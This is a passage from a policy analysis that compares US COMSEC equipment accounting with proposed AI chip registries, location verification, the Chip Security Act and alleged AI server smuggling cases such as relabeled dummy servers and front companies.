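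More kinds of organization may also hold CHVPs. State, local and tribal governments, police and fire departments, health services and companies that run critical infrastructure can use them with a federal agency's sponsorship. Lawful permanent residents may have access to a keyed CHVP if they meet the security requirements, while the Army normally limits even unkeyed CCIs to citizens.

If a county emergency office needs to exchange Secret information with a federal agency, the agency obtains the device, signs an agreement with the county, trains the users and arranges any clearances they need. It also orders the key, and loads it if the county is not authorized to. The county mainly has to protect the device and keep its property records up to date. Much of the burden has moved to the agency, which must still account for the key under the full COMSEC rules.

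The table compares the three categories when the equipment contains no key:

| | Classified equipment | CCI | CHVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold it | People with a clearance and a need for it | Federal agencies and approved contractors, normally through U.S. citizens, who need no clearance; foreign governments after a release decision | Federal agencies and contractors; other American bodies with a federal sponsor; foreign governments after a release decision |
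| How the holder tracks it | In a COMSEC account | In a COMSEC account or an equivalent system, usually by serial number | In an ordinary property system or a COMSEC system |
| What a loss triggers | A COMSEC incident report | A COMSEC incident report and, in the Army, a formal investigation | A report to the agency's own security authority |

If a CHVP disappears with a key in it, the agency must notify NSA and the key's managers. It must also notify NSA if there is evidence that someone has stolen, sabotaged or tampered with an unkeyed unit. But the committee also lists "known or suspected theft" of an unkeyed unit among the incidents that need not be reported to NSA. An agency that wanted to avoid attention could therefore treat a theft as exempt from reporting, and NSA would have trouble spotting a pattern of thefts across several agencies.

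The CHVP category still exists, but the committee seems to have replaced the 2012 instruction, so some of the details may have changed. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) Encryption*, a manufacturer's product page with a 2026 copyright date, cites a version dated September 9, 2019. The Department of Defense requires an inventory of COMSEC equipment that includes both CCIs and CHVPs, so its units must still track CHVPs.

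### Layers of commercial products

NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program is another way to avoid the burden of special equipment. An agency combines two or more commercial security products according to NSA's guidance, and the approved combination can replace a single government-certified device. The Committee on National Security Systems excludes these combinations from the CHVP category unless NSA has approved an individual component as a CHVP.

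With two layers of encryption, an adversary who finds a flaw in one product still has to get through the other. Suppose each product has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both products have one is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The benefit is much smaller if the products share a flaw, for example because both manufacturers use the same faulty software library.

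An adversary can buy such products too, so accounting for them cannot keep their designs secret. An agency still has to protect its installed equipment, and NSA sets separate handling rules for each approved type of solution. According to a comparison by General Dynamics Mission Systems, the individual products are cheap, but extra equipment and higher lifetime costs offset some of the saving. General Dynamics sells the competing single-device encryptors, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, an agency with two products to configure and update would plausibly save on accounting and spend more on maintenance.

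### Wide use and public algorithms

NSA may have relaxed the accounting rules because it had begun to approve public algorithms, so that a lost device revealed less. The change is therefore not clear evidence that accounting rules become lighter whenever equipment spreads to enough people.

Wide use seems to have persuaded the government to stop classifying cryptographic equipment, but not to stop tracking it, so wide use alone is a weak explanation for lighter accounting. The STU-III became available to nearly every defense contractor, yet NSA still tracked each telephone by serial number and required a count every six months. The Navy was still reporting COMSEC equipment to a central office in 2010, when it had 440,000 items.

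Two versions of the same product show the role of algorithms. General Dynamics Mission Systems sells a small network encryptor called the TACLANE-Nano, which is a CCI, and a variant called the C175N, which is a CHVP. The manufacturer recommends the CHVP version for unmanned vehicles, remote offices and equipment that troops may have to leave behind. Losses are likely in these settings, and a full incident report for every missing unit would be a nuisance. But a CHVP must contain only unclassified components and algorithms, so an agency cannot turn a Nano into one by using it in such settings.

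CHVPs are also limited to information classified Secret or below, so this comparison is inconclusive. NSA may have accepted lighter accounting partly because the information was less sensitive. The most likely explanation is that the need to share equipment widely gave the government a reason to lighten the accounting, and public algorithms made it safe to do so.

Only the first half of this explanation applies to AI chips. They have many owners who would welcome lighter rules, but a diverted chip is useful for its computing power, which does not change if its design becomes public. The CCI category is therefore the better precedent, because the government let many more people hold the equipment while still tracking it by serial number. Age may be the closest equivalent to a public algorithm. Once newer chips are much faster, a rival gains less from an old one, so a registry could move it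 to a lighter category or stop tracking it.

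## What AI chip registries would record and what US law would require

AI chip registries exist mostly as proposals, in research papers and in one bill before Congress. Some researchers want a registry to help the United States enforce its export controls, chiefly by stopping chips from reaching China, while others want one so that governments could verify compliance with a future AI treaty. The bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to show that exported chips have not gone to prohibited countries. It would also let the Commerce Department decide whether to keep a registry.

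### Registries for enforcing export controls

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed an early version of an AI chip registry in 2023. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes it as requiring companies to report when they possess an AI chip, transfer it or take it out of service. These reports correspond fairly closely to the receipt, transfer report and destruction report in COMSEC accounting. Since companies would report chips they already possess, the registry could include chips sold before it started. But the government would have trouble noticing an owner who didn't report older chips, unless sellers provided past sales records.

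Sastry and colleagues propose that chipmakers, sellers and resellers report transfers to an international registry. A seller's report is a useful check on the buyer's, as it is for transfers of controlled cryptographic items.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) contains the most detailed plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, would keep a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. Ideally, the registry would cover chips that a foreign buyer later sends to another country, but that depends on cooperation from foreign governments and companies.

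BIS would then pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check the serial numbers and look for tampering. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection. If a company had illegally sold one in ten of its chips, a request for 30 random chips would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one it could not produce.

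COMSEC auditors travel to the equipment they check, but under this proposal owners would ship chips to the auditor. This suits foreign data centers because nobody from the US government has to enter the building. The deadline is the weak point, since an owner might fly a chip back from a neighboring country in 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest requiring an established shipping company, whose records would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong place.

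They expect the burden on owners to be small. Data centers already know how to remove chips because they replace faulty ones. In one study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. BIS could also lend a replacement while it checks the original. The study covered A100s and H100s, however, and the owner of a newer machine with several chips on one board may have to send the whole board.

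For high-risk exports, Avellar and Grunewald would add on-site inspections, in which inspectors would compare a random sample of serial numbers with the company's records. Inspectors can do this properly only if they know which chips should be there, and BIS often doesn't. Its license applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. A COMSEC auditor starts with the central office's list. Without such a list, an inspector may notice only gross discrepancies, such as a building too small for the number of chips shipped to it.

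Serial numbers on labels are also easy to fake. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works, which is also the Navy's test for sealed CCIs. That test cannot identify a specific unit. Cryptographic attestation is a stronger test, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

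Inspectors could also check the chips by video, using fixed cameras or directing an employee who carries a camera through the data center. To guard against a fake feed, they would make unexpected requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code. Video inspection costs less than a visit but is easier to fake.

Resale is harder to deal with. AI chips often pass through a distributor and then one of many small resellers before they reach a data center. Under current rules, Nvidia and the companies that build servers are generally not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. They must not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if they see warning signs. These duties are far weaker than the COMSEC rule, which keeps the sender accountable until the recipient signs.

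### How location verification works

A registry could use location verification to check where a chip is between inspections. In the version researchers discuss most, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a short message. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometers from the server. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers, or within 900 kilometers if the signal traveled at the full speed of light, and both distances rule out mainland China.

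A slow reply is much less informative about a chip's location. If a reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away, far enough to be in Beijing, but it could also be in Singapore on a congested network. An owner can therefore hide a chip's location by delaying its replies, and the registry has to treat persistently slow replies as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of diversion.

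Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private fiber and other fast connections could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This deception should work mainly against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, because no connection can exceed the physical limit on signal speed. An adversary who controlled a landmark server could falsify the measurements. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

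The estimated cost is under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. These sums are small for a company of Nvidia's size, but they exclude the cost of investigating chips that fail to reply.

Location verification does not cover shipping and storage, because a chip cannot reply until it is installed and connected to a network. Signed receipts are most useful at these stages, which is a good reason to use both methods. Location verification also needs a registry to be of much use, since a reply from near Singapore is reassuring only if the chip is supposed to be there. Avellar and Grunewald list a central registry of chips and their locations among the defenses against evasion.

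One chip that stops replying may have failed, but thousands that stop at once would be hard to explain innocently. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* makes a similar point about scale in secret training runs spread over many sites. Such runs are less efficient than training in one cluster and so need more chips, which makes them harder to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's chips.

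### Registries for verifying a treaty

Researchers who envision a treaty tend to propose tracking chips from the factory onward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers and their suppliers register their facilities with an international body and report how many chips they produce, the chips' technical specifications, and where the chips go. The body would conduct regular and surprise audits of production and sales records. Individual serial numbers, perhaps recorded on a blockchain, are an optional addition.

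Reporting without the serial numbers would resemble accounting by quantity. The international body would know that a factory shipped 50,000 chips to a distributor, but not which of them the distributor later resold. It would also know little about chips sold before reporting began.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further by proposing a unique identifier for each advanced chip and a record of its life from fabrication to destruction. It rates such a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the relevant level of miniaturization in 2023. It compares the registry to accounting for nuclear material, but CCIs may be a closer comparison. Chips, like CCIs, are separate objects that a factory can number, while inspectors weigh and sample much nuclear material in bulk.

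A treaty on AI would probably also limit how chips are used, which possession records cannot show. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later retrieve the snapshots and compare them with the developer's account of the training run. Shavit would monitor the chip supply mainly to stop anyone from building up a stock hidden from inspectors.

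*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses registries in which data-center operators record each job their chips run. An operator could disguise a large training run by logging it as several small jobs, so a brief log gives little assurance. A detailed log of each training run would be more convincing but would reveal much more about the operator's work.

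The strictest of these plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors would continuously verify all chip use at declared clusters. Owners could keep using their chips, for example to run existing chatbots, as long as inspectors could confirm that the use was permitted. Otherwise, owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off.

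COMSEC accounting has no counterpart to monitoring how chips are used. The central office of record records who has a radio but not what the user says over it. The CCI precedent therefore applies to a treaty's provisions on chip ownership and offers little guidance on monitoring use.

### The proposals and COMSEC accounting compared

The table compares the main ownership registries and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act with the parts of the COMSEC system. The export-control column combines Fist and Grunewald's reports with Avellar and Grunewald's checks.

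| COMSEC part | Export-control registry | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Yes, for each chip | Optional | Not specified |
| Account | Owner of each chip | Registered chipmakers and suppliers | Current user of each product, if Commerce keeps a record |
| Transfer report | Yes | Chipmakers and suppliers report sales | No automatic report; Commerce may demand information |
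| Central record | Kept by BIS | Kept by an international body | Optional, kept by Commerce |
| Inventory | Possible duty to keep inventory logs | No count by buyers | One of several permitted methods |
| Audit | Inspections, video checks and random returns | Regular and surprise audits of records | One of several permitted methods |
| Loss report | No separate report; a missing chip prompts an investigation | None | Optional |

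All three lack anything like a named custodian, which matters because the owners are companies, and a shell company can disappear. Loss reporting is also weak or missing in all three. An honest data center may be the first to learn that a thief or a dishonest employee has taken its chips, and BIS would want to know quickly. Researchers may have paid loss reports little attention because they expect smugglers to be the problem, and smugglers will not report themselves.

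### Export rules that already require accounting

Some foreign data centers already have to keep something like a COMSEC account. In 2024, BIS introduced a program that lets it approve a data center in advance to receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. According to Avellar and Grunewald, approved data centers must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, the same interval as a Navy inventory. The program covers only companies that choose to apply, and they have good reason to comply because they could lose access to chips.

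The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have given the government much more information about chip exports. The rule, issued in January, required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for lower-risk cases, and updated the data-center program. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025. That month the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so it never became a working system of worldwide records.

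### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House bill. In *Action Alert* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to approve it. The committee did so on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Huizenga's office. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States should not export AI chips without confidence that they will stay out of the Chinese military's hands.

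The bill then became part of negotiations over the annual defense bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute the late push for stricter chip controls to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive that drew attention to how the government policed chip sales to China. Eastland of Bloomberg, quoting unnamed sources, reported that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4, 2026, to attach the Chip Security Act to the defense bill. They had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the act had a good chance of becoming law.

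The account below follows the text that Huizenga offered in June as an amendment to the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final law may differ, though Eastland's sources described the last changes as minimal.

The central requirement is that each exported AI chip must have a "chip security mechanism", which can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. These countries include those under an American arms embargo and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds. The June text allows four kinds of mechanism:

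- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements by a company with American headquarters, its subsidiary or another reliable entity that it can account for all its chips
- location verification with a landmark server, through secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that gives Commerce significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a country of concern

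A mechanism can therefore be something outside the chip, such as an inspection in person. An American company that relies on its own statements must show that it continuously controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Its role is similar to a COMSEC custodian's, except that no witness confirms its statements. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept statements from an American cloud company in Ireland but require both inspections and location verification from a little-known reseller in Malaysia.

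Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, was reading the March version of the bill, but the June version has the same wording. The objection has some force because the June version does not require serial numbers, which make COMSEC audits hard to cheat even when they are announced. Commerce could require both serial numbers and short-notice visits by regulation, and audits with neither would be easy to evade.

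#### Records and loss reports

The closest provision to a registry in the June text allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips that lists each chip's location and current user. The department may also verify ownership and location, and it may require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or transfers the chips to supply the information it needs. The text sets no schedule for updating the record and does not require companies to report every sale.

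The duty to report a loss has become weaker. An earlier version, published by the House Select Committee on China, gave Commerce 180 days to require license holders to tell BIS promptly when they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. In the June text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement.

If Commerce does include one, however, the reporting trigger would be stricter. A company would have to report whenever the security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was not in a country of concern, even if the company had no evidence of theft. It would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This resembles the Navy's rule that an item counts as lost if the unit cannot produce the record of its transfer. Neither version sets a deadline in hours, as the rules for CCIs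 do.

#### Which chips the act covers

The act applies to AI chips designed or marketed for data centers and to computers and other products that contain them. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. Under the definition, the regulated product can be either a chip or a whole computer, so Commerce would still have to decide which to account for.

Chips inside the United States are exempt, although a smuggler could buy them there and ship them abroad without a license. The main requirement begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a data center in Singapore would therefore not need a security mechanism as long as it stayed with the same owner. If the Commerce Department reads the text broadly, its power to verify and record chips extends to those that "ha[ve] been exported" under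 earlier rules, so it could still ask about chips already abroad.

The June text refers simply to a product "that has been exported", with no starting date.

#### Deadlines

The periods run from the day the act becomes law. The last column assumes that the president signs it on December 31, 2026.

| Time allowed | What Commerce must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs | July 29, 2027 |
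| 270 days | Propose regulations | September 27, 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require mechanisms on exported chips | December 31, 2027 |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess whether to require stronger mechanisms | December 31, 2028, for the first assessment |

After an assessment, Commerce could take up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms. Rehman considers these periods far too long given the pace of AI development. They are upper limits, though. Commerce would also have only about three months to finish the rules after proposing them, which is short for a regulation that affects companies in many countries.

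The June text also gives Commerce more discretion over how much to require. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, called for mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version limits the requirement to what Commerce itself recommends to Congress.

### The official cost estimate

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would add work for BIS equivalent to 10 full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for exporters without licenses and prepare reports to Congress. Those tasks do not include counting chips in foreign data centers, so the estimate seems to assume that companies or private auditors would do most of the counting.

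The budget office also expects the act's mandate to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law for flagging an expensive mandate. This estimate covers only companies that need no license but would have to answer Commerce's requests for information. The law governing such estimates does not count a condition on an export license as a mandate, so the estimate leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on inspections or location verification, which could be the act's largest cost.

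### Whether the requirements are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he recalled that they answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is one of the bill's sponsors, so his account should be read with some caution.

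Nvidia's later conduct partly supports him. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented this as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

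TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the program also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not given a timetable, penalties for refusing, or details of how it will verify locations. Existing installations show that Nvidia can collect such data from willing customers, but not whether the system would work against customers who want to deceive Nvidia.

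The act permits on-site inventories as well as location verification. Location verification at scale is new, but the military has counted encryption equipment for decades, so it is hard to argue that the act as a whole is infeasible. The better objection is that counting may cost too much or fail to catch people who cheat.

### Privacy and foreign competitors

Foreign owners may not want an American company or agency to monitor their data centers. Some countries also have privacy laws or require companies to keep data within the country. The June text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in such countries and to be flexible where necessary. When Commerce considers stronger mechanisms, it must give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

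How much a mechanism reveals depends on its design. A simple location check needs only an empty message and a signed reply, whereas Fleet Intelligence continuously collects data about how the machines are running. An inventory reveals serial numbers but requires letting an outsider into the building. None of these necessarily shows who is using the chips, since a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing any hardware. The Commerce Department addressed remote access separately in new rules that took effect on November 19, 2026.

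Some buyers may also fear that the United States could switch their chips off. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or physical changes to the hardware for location verification. This should make American chips easier to sell, but it also means that a diverted chip would keep working, whereas NSA could cut a missing STU-III off from the secure network.

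If tracking makes American chips less attractive, buyers may turn to other suppliers, whose chips would be outside the system. Commerce would have to assess foreign competition every year. It could waive the act's requirements only if it found that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. Under these conditions, Commerce could not easily grant a waiver just because sales had slowed.

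Supporters also argue that tracking could increase sales. A draft of the bill held by the House Rules Committee suggested that secure chips would let the government relax export controls and approve larger shipments to more partner countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such changes. Buyers have a reason to accept inspections if doing so gets them chips sooner, just as foreign governments accept American checks in return for encryption equipment.

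## Chip smuggling cases tested against custodial accounting

COMSEC accounting mostly catches carelessness. It worked poorly against John Walker, who copied keys while the inventories balanced. Chip smugglers also intend to deceive from the start. By November 2026, the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

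### Dummy servers in Southeast Asia

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the men deceived it.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. The paperwork named Company-1 as the end user, but the company allegedly had a shipping firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went there between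 late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

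The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers for the inspections. The manufacturer's auditors saw some of them in August 2025. In December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The relabeling suggests that they expected the inspectors to read serial numbers and not just count boxes.

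The Department of Justice credits an FBI investigation but does not explain what prompted it. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible but does not settle the case against Liaw and Chang.

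In late 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, a Greek summary of reporting by The Information, describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers and attached them to other machines when they expected a check. Five unnamed smugglers said Supermicro's recent checks had not caught them. Anonymous smugglers are unreliable sources, but their account is consistent with the later indictment.

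### A front company in Florida

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a smaller scheme. Prosecutors charged four people who allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Janford never took part in a real estate transaction. One of the four, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company.

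The group first found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company, according to the indictment as Fortune (2025) reports it. The defendants allegedly wrote fake contracts and lied about where the chips were going. Two exports, between October 2024 and January 2025, took 400 A100 chips to China. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme. These are allegations, and the press release does not explain how investigators found the scheme.

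COMSEC rules would probably have stopped Janford before its first purchase, because an official reviewing its application for an account would have asked why a property company needed 400 AI chips. The Chip Security Act would not add this review for purchases inside the United States, and a smuggler who was already lying about the destination might well ignore the Act's export requirements.

### The Megaspeed allegations

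Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that Alice Huang founded in 2023, has not been charged with a crime. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* puts Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.6 billion, based on Bloomberg's review of trade records.

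The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. That September, an official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, describes the visit. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

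In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check and interviewed Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, it issued a public statement with the Commerce Department, citing "inaccurate information circulating" about the case (Department of Justice, 2026).

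The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List that month, so they now need a license to buy American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys all relevant laws, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

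### What each check would have caught

In the table, we assume that the allegations about Company-1 and Janford are true and, solely for this test, that Megaspeed diverted chips.

| Check | Company-1 | Janford | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed transfer report | Unlikely to help, because the seller's staff were involved | Would have linked 400 chips to a company with no use for them | Useful if suppliers' records and Megaspeed's disagreed |
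| Count by serial number | Defeated by moving the stickers | Would have found the chips missing | Needs a second visit to see whether the same boxes are still there |
| Surprise audit | Likely to work if inspectors tested the machines | Likely to work | Might have caught equipment in transit |
| Location verification | Likely to raise suspicion, because a dummy cannot reply | Doubtful for chips as old as the A100 | Works only after installation |

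Receipts are a weak check on Company-1 because the servers did arrive there. The company could have signed for them truthfully and then sent them on without telling anyone.

A serial number identifies a machine only if nobody can move it to another one. A sticker that comes off with a hair dryer offers little protection, so a chip registry would need serial numbers that inspectors could read electronically from the chips themselves.

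A working server would also have been hard to fake. If half the machines in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who switched on five at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. A warehouse may not have enough power and cooling to run these servers, but the inspector could have sent the five to a nearby data center.

#### Surprise and frequency

The Company-1 case supports Rehman's complaint that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act need not be unannounced. Rehman compared the bill unfavorably with nuclear inspections, which include short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. Company-1 allegedly had to bring in fake equipment and relabel it, which would have been harder at short notice. But a surprise visit alone would not have been enough, because the dummies already existed by August and inspectors would still have had to tell them from real servers.

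These cases are weak evidence of how many overseas checks the Commerce Department can make in a year. Reports describe two on-site checks of Megaspeed, about nine months apart, although it was a very large buyer and already under suspicion. The June 2025 check also needed help from the Singaporean police, so the department cannot decide alone how often to make checks.

Ten officers who each completed one check a week for 45 weeks would make 450 checks a year. If 2,000 foreign sites held controlled chips, the officers would inspect the average site about every four and a half years, compared with every two years for a Navy COMSEC account. They would do better to visit suspicious sites more often instead of visiting every site in turn.

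#### Location signals as a guide for inspectors

They could use location verification to identify those sites. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports the views of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its members valued location checks as a way to direct attention to chips that had stopped responding or appeared in an unexpected country, but did not think the checks would prevent diversion. Early versions were accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which could cause false alarms near borders.

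Company-1 could have explained the silence by saying that its servers were still in storage, and the false leases would have made it seem to have somewhere to install them. That excuse would have become less believable each month, since few companies leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in boxes for long. Janford's A100s are a harder case because, as Tang and Tran wrote in February 2026, Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on its Blackwell chips, which are two generations newer.

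### After a diversion comes to light

When NSA stops trusting a COMSEC account, it can withhold new keys and withdraw the account's authority to hold equipment. A private company owns its chips and needs nothing further from the government to run them.

The Entity List mainly affects future purchases, and its effect on those is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them come from Taiwan and the listing lacked a designation that extends it to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Either way, Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has. The listing also came 17 months after the on-site check, whereas a Navy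 account that fails an audit is normally audited again within 90 days.

The government has sometimes let buyers keep chips they obtained without a license. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department said that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a license. According to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favors stricter controls, the same guidance let firms that had bought controlled items without a license keep using them until further notice. A COMSEC account that had obtained radios without authority could not expect to keep using them.

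Host governments may have more power over installed chips than the United States does. NextShark reports that after the November listing, Malaysia said it would tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies. An AI server is useless without a building and electricity, so refusing to host it comes close to closing a COMSEC account, although the owner might still move the server to another country.

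Prompt discovery also helps less with chips than with cryptographic equipment. Changing the key contains most of the damage from a lost radio, but a diverted chip keeps computing however soon the government learns of the diversion, so discovery helps mainly by stopping the next shipment.

Suppose that all $2.5 billion of Company-1's servers went to China at a steady rate over two years, or about $24 million worth a week. With an effective check every six months, up to $625 million worth could leave before anyone noticed. With a monthly check, the limit would be about $100 million. The alleged shipments in spring 2025 were much faster than this average, so the potential losses between checks were probably larger. Frequent checks are therefore valuable, even though they cannot recover servers that have already been diverted.

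### Renting computing power

A company in Beijing can rent AI chips in Malaysia over the internet, whereas someone must be physically present to use a STU-III secure telephone. The rented chips stay at their registered address, so the serial numbers match and every location check succeeds. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its Nvidia equipment to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. If that is all Megaspeed did, a perfectly accurate registry would have shown nothing wrong.

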